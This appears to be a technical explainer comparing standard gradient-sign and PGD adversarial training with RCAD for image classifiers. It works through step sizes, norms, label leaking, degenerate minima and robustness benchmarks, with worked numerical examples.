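# Large-step adversarial perturbations and standard adversarial training: step size, direction of the model update, and behaviour off distribution

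## Confidence, perturbed inputs and inputs unlike the training data

A classifier is a program that gives each input, such as a photograph, a label from a fixed list. Most image classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights using labelled examples. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. The change can be too faint for a person to notice. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reported that networks often mislabel such inputs with high confidence.

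Standard adversarial training alters an input by a small step and trains the network to give the altered input its original label. *Adversarial Unlearning* (Setlur, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2022) proposes Reducing Confidence along Adversarial Directions (RCAD), which takes a step about ten times larger and trains the network to be unsure about the result. RCAD aims to improve accuracy on ordinary test inputs, whereas standard adversarial training aims to make the network resistant to attack.

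### Scores, loss and entropy

A classifier first computes one score per label. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, a textbook page, works through a case with three labels, cat, chicken and dog, and scores of 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3. The softmax function turns scores $o_j$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{o_j}}{\sum_k e^{o_k}}$$

The exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, which add up to about 13.09, so the probabilities come out at 0.21 for cat, 0.69 for chicken and 0.10 for dog. The model's confidence is the probability of its most likely label, here 0.69. (Where the text names a label, confidence means the probability of that label.)

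Cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If a model gives a picture a probability of 0.69 for "chicken" and 0.10 for "dog", the loss is 0.37 if the picture shows a chicken and 2.30 if it shows a dog. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average of this loss over the unaltered training examples. It favours high confidence, because the loss keeps falling as the probability of the correct label rises, even after the model has the right answer. For example, when a simple model such as a linear classifier already classifies every training example correctly, multiplying all its weights by a constant above one lowers the loss further and moves the probabilities towards 0 and 1 without changing any predicted label.

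Predictive entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability:

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

For the example, the three terms are 0.33, 0.26 and 0.23, and the entropy is 0.82. Entropy is lowest, at 0, when one label has all the probability. For three labels, it is highest, at log 3 (about 1.10), when each has a probability of one third.

Entropy, unlike the loss, can be computed without the correct label. Suppose a model gives a picture of a chicken a probability of 0.98 for cat and 0.01 for each of the two other classes. The model is confidently wrong, so its entropy is very low (0.11) and its loss is very high (4.61). Equal probabilities would give a loss of 1.10 whichever label was correct.

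### Moving the input instead of the weights

A gradient lists how fast a quantity changes as each of several numbers changes. Training holds the picture fixed and uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights to adjust them so that the loss falls. An attacker holds the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input, which has one entry per pixel value, to change the picture so that the loss rises. AI Village's tutorial *Gradient Attacks* compares the loss to a height map, on which training moves downhill and the attack moves uphill.

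Suppose that brightening one pixel by one unit adds 0.5 to the cat score, subtracts 1.0 from the chicken score and adds 0.2 to the dog score. The gradient of the loss with respect to the scores is the probabilities minus the correct answer, which for a chicken is (0.21, −0.31, 0.10). Multiplying each score's change by the matching entry in this gradient and adding the results gives 0.44, which is positive, so brightening the pixel raises the loss. Brightening it by 0.1 lowers the chicken's probability from 0.69 to 0.66 and raises the loss from 0.37 to 0.42, close to what the gradient predicts. In a deep network, the backpropagation algorithm computes this number for every pixel at once. Shifting the pixels accordingly produces a perturbed input.

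Standard adversarial training and RCAD both move the picture in a direction that raises the loss, but they update the model in different directions. The direction of the update means whether a training step raises or lowers the model's confidence on the perturbed input. Standard adversarial training lowers the cross-entropy loss on the perturbed picture with its original label, so the probability of "chicken" goes up. RCAD raises the predictive entropy on the perturbed picture, so the probabilities move towards an even spread.

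The two updates can oppose each other, but they partly agree when the perturbation has already fooled the model into giving cat a probability of 0.98. Both then take probability away from cat and move some of it to chicken. Entropy is highest when each label has a probability of one third, so the update that raises entropy stops there, whereas the one that lowers the loss keeps pushing chicken towards 1.

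### Step sizes and norms

The plainest way to perturb an input is to add a multiple of the gradient itself, $x + \alpha \nabla_x L$, where $L$ is the loss and α the step size. Pixels with a steep slope then move a lot and the rest hardly at all. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the gradient-sign step instead, also known as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

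This moves every coordinate by exactly ε, up or down, however steep or shallow its slope.

A norm is a rule for boiling a whole perturbation down to one size. The L∞ norm, or max norm, is the largest change to any single coordinate. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the L1 norm adds up the absolute changes, and L0 counts the coordinates that changed. Take a four-pixel image whose loss gradient is (0.44, −0.10, 0.02, 0.02), and apply each kind of step with the same number, 0.05:

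| Step | Change to the four pixels | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient sign, ε = 0.05 | +0.05, −0.05, +0.05, +0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Raw gradient, α = 0.05 | +0.022, −0.005, +0.001, +0.001 | 0.022 | 0.023 | 0.029 |

On real images, a gradient-sign step can move the input much farther than a raw-gradient step with the same step size. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, consists of 3,072 numbers, so a gradient-sign step of 0.05 covers an L2 distance of about 2.8. In a tutorial, AI Village measured raw gradients on some CIFAR-10 pictures and found L2 lengths between 0.003 and 0.000002. A raw-gradient step of 0.05 would move those pictures by 0.00015 at most, and the tutorial's raw-gradient attack failed, as expected. Dividing the gradient by its L2 length before stepping fixes this, because the picture then moves exactly the chosen L2 distance.

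The claim that RCAD's step is ten times larger is based on the step sizes Setlur and colleagues give, about 0.5 for RCAD and 0.05 for the adversarial methods they compare it with. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because their formula for RCAD multiplies the step size by the raw gradient, while their formula for adversarial training multiplies it by the gradient's sign. The distance RCAD moves an image therefore also depends on the length of the gradient, which shrinks as the model becomes confident and correct. The perturbed images in their paper look very different from the originals, which is good evidence that the step was large in practice, but the ratio of ten is not a measured ratio of distances. The strength of the gradient-sign attack in their robustness test is also unclear. They state it as 0.05 in the L1 norm, which taken literally is an average change of 0.000016 per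 coordinate on a CIFAR-10 image. In the max norm, the usual measure for this attack, it would be a change of 0.05 to every coordinate.

Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model, in which a score is a weighted sum of the inputs, to explain why a change of 0.05 per pixel can matter. A gradient-sign step changes each input only slightly, but all the changes move the score in the same direction, so their effects add up. If there are $n$ inputs and the weights have average magnitude $m$, the step shifts the score by $\varepsilon m n$. With 3,072 inputs, an average weight magnitude of 0.01 and ε of 0.05, the shift is about 1.5, which is more than the gap of 1.2 between chicken and cat in the example above.

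For a linear two-label model the gradient-sign step is the most damaging perturbation that its max-norm limit allows. For a deep network it is only a good guess, because the slope changes along the way. FGSM is a single-step attack: it computes one gradient and makes one move. Multi-step attacks recompute the gradient as they go. The most common of them is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training*, write as

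$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_t} L)\big)$$

The projection, Proj, keeps the perturbed input within distance ε of the original and within the valid range of pixel values. PGD therefore has two size settings, α for each step and ε for the total. The code in the tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* runs PGD for 20 steps with α = 0.01 and ε = 0.1. The steps alone could change a pixel by 0.2, but the projection limits the change to 0.1. FGSM is the special case of PGD with a single step and α equal to ε.

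### Three kinds of unfamiliar input

An off-distribution input is one unlike the training data, through either covariate shift or semantic shift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs that leaves the probability of each label given the input the same. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses semantic shift to mean the appearance of classes that training never included. Covariate shift covers both deliberate attacks and accidental damage, so a finer division is useful here.

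Attacked images are nearly identical to ordinary ones and keep their labels, so a classifier should ideally still label a chicken with faint noise over it as a chicken. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) also allows the classifier to decline to answer. It sets a confidence threshold that rejects at most 1% of the clean test images the model classifies correctly, and counts errors only among the inputs that pass. A wrong label on an attacked image therefore doesn't count as an error if its confidence is below the threshold. If the classifier must label every input, lower confidence doesn't help when the top label is still wrong.

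**Corrupted images**, typically affected by blur or sensor noise, have also changed in appearance and kept their content, but nobody chose the change to fool a network. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced test sets for such corruptions and distinguished them from worst-case attacks. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) defines a network as robust to a corruption when it performs about as well on corrupted images as on clean ones. The network's confidence should fall only as much as the corruption weakens the evidence in the image. In an example from *Dive into Deep Learning*, a blurry photograph is 60% likely to show a shirt and 40% likely to show a T-shirt. The expected loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities are exactly 0.6 and 0.4, so an even split would be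 an error, as would too much confidence in either label.

**Inputs with no valid label** include a photograph of a horse shown to the cat, chicken and dog classifier, or a square of random noise. Accuracy is undefined for these inputs because none of the available labels is correct. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) says the model should make no prediction on them. A classifier that outputs probabilities should therefore give them low confidence, so that a threshold can reject them.

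These demands conflict, because a model that lost confidence on everything unfamiliar would do well on the horse and badly on the blurry chicken. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that detectors built to flag unknown classes rely so heavily on changes of appearance that they easily mistake a known class in an unfamiliar style for an unknown one.

RCAD in effect treats an image perturbed by a large step as having no valid label. Setlur and colleagues argue that such an image no longer resembles the training data and that its label is uncertain, so the model should be trained to predict every class with equal probability. This is plausible for the images they show, but a large step does not always make the label uncertain. Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed handwritten digits by 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 and noted that people could still read them without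 difficulty, since nearly all the pixels in those images are black or white. On such data a large step can leave the label intact, and RCAD then trains the model to be less confident about an image that has a correct label.

### Two choices, four methods

Step size and the direction of the update are separate choices, and each of the four combinations has a published method. Standard adversarial training, with FGSM or PGD, takes a small step and raises confidence in the original label. RCAD takes a large step and lowers confidence, so comparing only these two methods cannot show which change produced a difference. Two other methods each change one choice. *Make Some Noise* (2022) introduces N-FGSM, which keeps the original label but enlarges the perturbation by adding random noise to the input before a gradient-sign step. Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), by Stutz and colleagues,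 keeps the perturbation within the usual small limit but trains for lower confidence.

| | Update raises confidence in the original label | Update lowers confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Small step** | Standard adversarial training (FGSM or PGD) | CCAT |
| **Large step** | N-FGSM | RCAD |

The grid simplifies the methods. "Large" in the bottom row covers more than one distance, because of the problem with units described above, and there are more than two kinds of update. Setlur and colleagues also tested label smoothing on perturbed inputs, in which the training target gives most of the probability to the original label and divides the rest among the others. They call this a relaxed version of RCAD and ran it with both small and large steps. Within a single training run, CCAT makes the target distribution more even the further a perturbed input lies from the original.

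## Gradient-sign adversarial training: a small step with the original label

Researchers had trained networks on adversarial examples before 2014, but finding each example took a slow numerical search. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with the gradient-sign step, which needs only one gradient, so they could generate new adversarial examples at every training update.

### Why many tiny changes add up

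A linear model's score is $w \cdot x + b$, where $b$ is a constant. A gradient-sign step shifts this score by $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$, where $\lVert w \rVert_1$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. With $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, the shift equals $\varepsilon mn$. For a given $m$, it grows in proportion to the number of inputs, although no single input changes by more than $\varepsilon$.

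Random noise of the same size changes the score far less, because its effects mostly cancel. If each coordinate moves up or down by ε at random and the weights are of similar size, the score typically changes by about $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, noise shifts the score by about 0.03, compared with 1.5 for the gradient-sign step.

Logistic regression, a linear model for two labels, shows what this does to the loss. Write the label $y$ as 1 or −1. The cross-entropy loss is $\log(1 + e^{-y(w \cdot x + b)})$, which is low when the margin, $y(w \cdot x + b)$, is large. The gradient-sign step lowers every example's margin by $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$, so the loss on the perturbed input is

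$$\log\left(1 + e^{\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1 - y(w \cdot x + b)}\right)$$

(The published formula also multiplies the ε term by $y$, which is correct only when $y = 1$.) Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. A logistic regression trained to tell 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on the original images and 99% after a step of ε = 0.25.

Deep networks are nonlinear, but designers build them from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected the same easily computed perturbation to work on them, and it did. With ε = 0.25, a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, mislabelled 89.4% of the perturbed MNIST digits. Its average confidence on those mistakes was 97.6%.

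### Training on clean and perturbed inputs together

The training objective mixes the loss on the clean input with the loss on the perturbed one:

$$\tilde{L} = c\,L(x, y) + (1 - c)\,L\big(x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y)),\, y\big)$$

The label $y$ is the same in both terms. Goodfellow and colleagues set the mixing weight $c$ to 0.5 in all their experiments and reported that this first guess worked well enough. Each update computes the input gradient for the current weights, builds the perturbed copies, and then adjusts the weights to lower the mixed loss. The adjustment treats the perturbation as fixed because the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere, so it does not account for how the next attack will change with the new weights.

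The MNIST results were as follows, with ε = 0.25 for the attacks:

| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error, 240 units per layer | 0.94% | 0.84% |
| Clean error, 1,600 units per layer | 1.14% | 0.782% (mean of five runs) |
| Error under gradient-sign attack | 89.4% | 17.9% |
| Average confidence on mistakes under attack | 97.6% | 81.4% |

Error under attack fell by four fifths, but the network was still highly confident when an attack succeeded. Experiments also supported the random-noise comparison. Training on digits with either 0.25 or −0.25 added at random to each pixel left the error under attack at 86.2%, and training with noise drawn uniformly between those values left it at 90.4%.

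The gain on clean digits is small. Test error fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, a difference of ten images in a test set of 10,000, and the best figure, 0.782%, was statistically tied with another method's 0.79%. When Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio scaled the method up to ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), clean accuracy fell by just under one percentage point. They suggest that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, a constraint that stops a model from fitting its training data too closely, which helps on a small dataset, where overfitting is the main problem. ImageNet models of the time still made many errors on their own training data, and a further constraint could increase those errors.

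### How small a small step is

On MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, a step of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white. Goodfellow and colleagues illustrated the attack on ImageNet with ε = 0.007. In the units of the network they attacked, this is 1/255 of the pixel range, the smallest change an 8-bit image can record. The MNIST step is about 64 times as large a share of the range.

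Both steps count as small, but for different reasons. The digits stay legible because nearly all their pixels are black or white. The ImageNet step changes each input by only a tiny amount, but a picture at the usual resolution has 150,528 inputs, compared with 784 for a digit. Summed over all inputs, the ImageNet step is therefore larger, at about 590 times the full range of a pixel, compared with 196 for the digit step.

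Later limits also varied with the dataset. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255, about 0.03, on CIFAR-10. Kurakin and colleagues went up to 16/255 on ImageNet. The limit also has a ceiling, because an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into uniform grey, as Mądry and colleagues point out. The numerical step size alone therefore doesn't separate standard adversarial training from RCAD. The MNIST step of 0.25 is five times the 0.05 that Setlur and colleagues give for the adversarial methods in their comparison, and half the 0.5 they give for RCAD. These ratios don't account for the difference in units.

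### What the update does to confidence

The loss on a perturbed input is minus the logarithm of the probability of the original label, so it falls exactly when that probability rises. Suppose a gradient-sign step has changed the chicken picture so that the model gives probabilities of 0.60 for cat, 0.30 for chicken and 0.10 for dog. The gradient of the loss with respect to the scores is then (0.60, −0.70, 0.10). Subtracting this gradient from the scores lowers the cat and dog scores and raises the chicken score, which increases the probability of chicken from 0.30 to 0.59. Training changes the scores indirectly, through the weights, but it pushes them in the same direction. The push weakens as the probability of chicken approaches 1 and never reverses.

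This describes one update, and it doesn't follow that the finished network is more confident than an ordinary one. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that robust networks have a confidence of about 60–70% on clean CIFAR-10 test images they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often reach 95% or more. The logistic formula suggests a reason. Multiplying all the weights by a constant above one scales both the margin and $\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$ by that constant. This lowers the loss on the perturbed input if the margin is the larger of the two, but raises it if the margin is the smaller, in which case the attack succeeds. Ordinary training can keep raising confidence once the network classifies every clean training example correctly, whereas adversarial training needs it to classify every perturbed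 example correctly as well, which is much harder. Some of the gap may also come from label smoothing, which lowers the target probability and is part of many recipes for robust networks.

Raising confidence in the original label makes sense only if that label is still correct for the perturbed input. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged this assumption when they compared adversarial training to asking for labels on new points, with a rule that "copies labels from nearby points" in place of the human labeller. The rule is safe for perturbations too small to see, but it can fail within the size limits that researchers now use.

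In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and collected the 2,629 that their best network got wrong. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one human gave it with high confidence. By that test, 727 images no longer fitted their labels. In 39% of these, most of the human raters made the same mistake as the network, typically because the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class. Three raters from one laboratory are too few to give an exact figure, and attacks on an unusually robust network like this one tend to produce more meaningful changes than attacks on an ordinary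 one. But the team's preliminary results suggest that attacks during training also create such images, and on those images the update makes the network more confident in a label that a person would reject.

### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3, a large image network, on ImageNet with gradient-sign examples. Its accuracy was 76.6% on clean images and 88.7% on images perturbed by 8/255. They named this increase in accuracy under attack "label leaking". Because the attack raised accuracy, accuracy under it does not measure the model's resistance.

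A linear two-label model shows how label leaking can arise. The gradient-sign step is −ε·sign(w) for every example labelled 1 and +ε·sign(w) for every example labelled −1. Each label therefore has its own fixed pattern, and a network that detects the pattern can output the right label without using the image. In a deep network the pattern also depends on the image, but Kurakin and colleagues believe that single-step perturbations stay regular enough for a network to recognise. Two observations support this view. The effect vanished when the attack did not use the true label, and also when the attack took several steps, which makes its output less predictable.

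They therefore recommended attacks that don't use the true label, such as a single step towards the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet for several combinations of training and attack, with ε in brightness levels out of 255. The figures come from separate runs, so the clean accuracies differ slightly.

| Training | Attack at test time | No attack | ε = 2 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
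|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | One step to least likely label | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| Gradient sign, true label | Gradient sign, true label | 76.6% | 86.2% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One step to least likely label | One step to least likely label | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.4% | 72.0% |
| One step to least likely label | Many steps to least likely label | 77.4% | 29.1% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

Label leaking does not explain the original MNIST result, in which error fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Kurakin and colleagues retested that classifier and found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test digits. The bottom row of the table shows a more serious problem. The network in that row was trained with a method that avoids leaking, but it still has almost no resistance to a multi-step attack. An ordinary network scored 0.7% under the same attack at ε = 16. Under another multi-step attack, which repeats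 the gradient-sign step with the true label, the adversarially trained network scored 23.2%, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 25.9%.

### Training that weakens the attack

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explained this failure in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. Single-step training lowers the loss at one point near each image, where the step lands. A network can achieve this as intended, by giving the right label everywhere within the limit. Alternatively, its loss can curve so sharply around each training image that the gradient there no longer points towards the damaging perturbations, so a single step misses them even though they still exist. Both solutions give a low training loss, so the objective does not favour the intended one. Tramèr and colleagues call the unintended solution a degenerate minimum.

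They looked for it in the Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained with steps towards the least likely label. The single-step attack reached on average 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack could reach on an ordinary Inception v3, but 7% on the adversarially trained network. The cosine similarity between the two attacks' directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, also fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The average gradient was longer than before, at 0.17 against 0.10, so the loss had not simply become flat around the images.

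Tramèr and colleagues exposed the weakness with a small change to the attack. They first moved the image half the allowed distance in a random direction, to get away from the sharply curved region, and then used the other half for the single gradient step. This raised the adversarially trained network's error from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps within the same total distance, starting from the image itself, caused an error of only 58.3%, so on this network a random first step worked better than one based on the gradient at the image.

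Perturbations computed on other networks support the same conclusion. The strongest of 20 such attacks tested by Tramèr and colleagues gave the adversarially trained network an error of 40.8%, compared with 26.6% for the single-step attack on its own gradient. Perturbations computed on the adversarially trained network were weak even against networks with no defence. In the original MNIST experiment, digits perturbed using an ordinary network's gradient had already caused slightly more errors in the adversarially trained network (19.6%) than digits perturbed using its own gradient (17.9%).

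One remedy, ensemble adversarial training, computes some of the perturbations on other networks whose weights stay fixed, so the training cannot influence them. This cut the highest error under copied attacks from 40.8% to about 34%, while clean error rose from 22.0% to about 24%. It did not protect the network against multi-step attacks that use its own gradient. Adding the random step during training did not solve the problem either. An MNIST network trained that way correctly classified over 90% of examples made with the random step, but only 18.0% under a 20-step attack. In some training runs, resistance to multi-step attacks disappears abruptly, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting.

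### Multi-step training

Mądry and colleagues start from the goal that single-step training only approximates. They look for weights θ that minimise the average of the worst loss within the limit:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. If the loss is small at the true inner maximum, no allowed perturbation can make the network misclassify the image. The gradient-sign step estimates that maximum using only the gradient at the original image. Mądry and colleagues instead use PGD, which starts from a random point within the perturbation limit and recomputes the gradient after each small step. Sharp curvature near the image then affects at most the first few steps, and the resulting perturbations are too varied to reveal the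 label.

Even PGD finds only a lower bound on the worst loss, so the guarantee depends on how close that bound is to the true maximum. To check this, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack 100,000 times around individual test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, although the perturbations were far apart. They conjecture that a network that resists PGD will resist any attack that relies only on gradients. This is good evidence about gradient attacks, but it does not rule out rare perturbations with much higher loss that these attacks miss.

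On MNIST, with 40 steps of 0.01 and a limit of 0.3, their network classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. But MNIST is unusually easy. Tramèr and colleagues note that rounding each pixel to black or white gives similar robustness without adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, which was harder, training with seven steps and a limit of 8/255 gave 87.3% accuracy on clean images, 56.1% under the gradient-sign attack and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. With ordinary training, the same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images.

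Kurakin and colleagues had also tried training on multi-step examples on ImageNet, but it didn't help. They suspected that their networks were too small. Mądry and colleagues found that size does matter, because small networks trained against PGD ended up giving every image the same label, even though ordinary training could make them accurate.

Multi-step training takes a lot of computation because every attack step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that the usual ten-step attack makes each training iteration take nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Their best CIFAR-10 network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train, even though the images are only 32 pixels wide. Some variants reduce the computation by using one backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation.

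### Where adversarial training stands

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests robust networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four strong attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares all 186 of the leaderboard's adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones. The table lists the most robust network for each dataset under a max-norm limit. The last column is an average over all the robust networks for that dataset, each compared with an ordinary network of the same or a related design.

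| Dataset and limit | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Average clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 7.59 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 17.47 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 8.52 points |

CIFAR-100 has the same kind of pictures as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. Clean accuracy does fall, but the size of the loss is uncertain because Bunzel had to use a related design instead of an exact match for about half of the networks. With exact matches only, the loss on CIFAR-100 shrinks to about 14 points. The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the leaderboard may not reflect later progress.

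Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 has risen from 45.8% in 2017 to about 75%, against a stronger set of attacks, largely because of bigger networks and millions of synthetic training images. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that scaling up networks and data further will level off near 90%, and that matching human accuracy would take around 10³⁰ operations. Their human raters would also have scored about 90% on the attacked images, assuming they correctly labelled every image that the network did. This agreement suggests that much of the remaining error comes from images whose labels are no longer correct after the attack, which more training should not fix.

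Networks that resist small perturbations also don't place the boundaries between categories where people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet networks disagreed and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four networks matched people's choices about half the time. The design guarantees that average, since the two networks in a pair always give opposite answers, but one network could still have done clearly better than the rest, and none did. Stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that weren't used to make the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, whereas people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

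The method has also been applied to text. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports adversarially training language models of different sizes to classify spam until a strong gradient-guided attack succeeded at most 10% of the time. The computation required grew with the number of parameters to the power 0.60, more slowly than the computation used in the models' original training. It fell from about 0.3% of the original training computation for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The choice of attack mattered, as it had for images, and no model trained against a weaker attack based on random tokens reached the 10% target.

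## Reducing confidence along adversarial directions (RCAD): a large step with lowered confidence

Adversarial training makes a network harder to attack, but the network usually loses some accuracy on clean images. Setlur and colleagues designed RCAD to raise clean accuracy instead. *Maximizing Entropy on Adversarial Examples Can Improve Generalization* (Setlur, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2022) presented an earlier version at a workshop under the name Maximum Predictive Entropy.

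### The objective, term by term

RCAD keeps the ordinary loss on the clean input and subtracts a multiple of the predictive entropy on a perturbed copy:

$$L_{\mathrm{RCAD}} = L(x, y) - \lambda\, H\big(x + \alpha \nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

Here $H(\cdot)$ is the entropy of the model's prediction for the input in brackets, α is the step size and λ sets how much the entropy counts. Training lowers the total, so it lowers the clean loss and raises the entropy. The published algorithm is a function of five lines, which do the following:

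1. Take an image, its label and the settings α and λ.
2. Compute the cross-entropy loss on the image.
3. Multiply the gradient of that loss with respect to the image by α, and add the result to the image.
4. Run the model on the perturbed image and compute the entropy of its prediction.
5. Return the loss minus λ times the entropy.

Setlur and colleagues say that RCAD differs from standard adversarial training in two ways, by taking a larger step and by lowering the model's confidence. The table compares RCAD's objective with that of Goodfellow and colleagues and shows several more differences. In the table, $x'$ is the perturbed input and $K$ is the number of labels.

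| | Gradient-sign adversarial training | RCAD |
|---|---|---|
| Clean term | $c\,L(x, y)$, with $c = 0.5$ | $L(x, y)$ |
| Perturbed input $x'$ | $x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$ | $x + \alpha \nabla_x L$ |
| Perturbed term | $(1 - c)\,L(x', y)$ | $-\lambda H(x')$ |
| Effect of the update on $x'$ | Raises the probability of $y$ | Evens out the probabilities |
| Where the perturbed term uses the label | In the step and in the update | In the step only |
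| Range of the perturbed term | From 0 upwards, without limit | From $-\lambda \log K$ to 0 |

The last row matters because λ is small. Setlur and colleagues set it to 0.02 on most datasets. With 100 labels, the entropy cannot exceed 4.61, so the perturbed term can change the total by at most 0.09.

Suppose a large step changes the chicken picture from the earlier example so that the model gives probabilities of 0.90 for cat, 0.04 for chicken and 0.06 for dog. The entropy is 0.39, which takes 0.008 off the total loss. An even split would take off 0.022. The gradient of the entropy term pushes the cat score down with a strength of 0.005, compared with 0.45 for the perturbed term in adversarial training, which is almost 90 times as strong. The entropy gradient also shrinks when the model is nearly certain. If the probability of cat were 0.998, the entropy term's push would be about 19 times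 weaker, while the push from the cross-entropy loss would grow slightly. RCAD therefore makes only a small correction to ordinary training, and the correction is weakest where the model is most overconfident.

### Spurious features and the case for a large step

The argument for RCAD starts from overfitting. In a small set of photographs, an irrelevant detail such as a background texture will match the labels by chance, and a large network can learn to rely on it. Setlur and colleagues argue that the adversarial direction contains many of these spurious features. A large step exaggerates them until the image no longer resembles the training data, and raising the entropy of the network's prediction on that image trains it not to rely on them. After a small step, the image still contains much of the genuine evidence for the label, so the same update would also train the network to rely less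 on that evidence. Setlur and colleagues prove a version of this argument for a linear model.

For photographs, the argument depends on which features the adversarial direction contains. Setlur and colleagues cite *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* by Ilyas and colleagues on this point, but that paper is best known for concluding that many of the features attacks exploit are patterns that people overlook but that predict the label in new data. Unlearning those patterns should reduce test accuracy. RCAD can help only if unlearning the chance patterns raises accuracy by more than unlearning the useful ones lowers it, which is most likely when training images are scarce.

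### How large the step is

The claimed tenfold difference in step size, 0.5 against 0.05, compares a multiple of the raw gradient with a multiple of its sign. On a 32×32 colour image, a gradient-sign step of 0.05 always covers an L2 distance of 0.05 × √3,072, or 2.77. With α = 0.5, RCAD's step covers the same distance only if the gradient has a length of 5.5, and ten times that distance only if the length is 55.

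The gradients that AI Village measured on CIFAR-10 pictures were far shorter, at 0.003 or less. The RCAD experiments used different pictures and a different network, so these measurements don't estimate RCAD's actual step, but they show that we can infer little about its length from the number 0.5 alone.

The gradient also shrinks as the model fits an example. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, give a formula that makes this explicit. If $w_j$ are the final-layer weights for label $j$, the gradient of the loss at the last hidden layer has the length

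$$\Big\lVert w_y - \sum_j p_j w_j \Big\rVert_2$$

As the probability of the correct label approaches 1, the sum approaches $w_y$ and the length approaches 0. In the chicken example, the gradient with respect to the three scores has length 0.39 when the probability of chicken is 0.69. It falls to 0.012 when that probability reaches 0.99 and the other two labels share the rest. If the network passes both gradients back to the pixels in the same way, the image moves 1/32 as far in the second case.

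RCAD therefore moves badly fitted images a long way and well-fitted images hardly at all, whereas a gradient-sign step moves them all equally. When the step is close to zero, the entropy term acts on the training image itself, which amounts to a confidence penalty on the training data. Setlur and colleagues describe this older technique as similar to label smoothing in principle and performance. The penalty would be mild. With 100 labels, λ = 0.02 and 99% confidence, it would cancel about 18% of the ordinary loss's push towards higher confidence.

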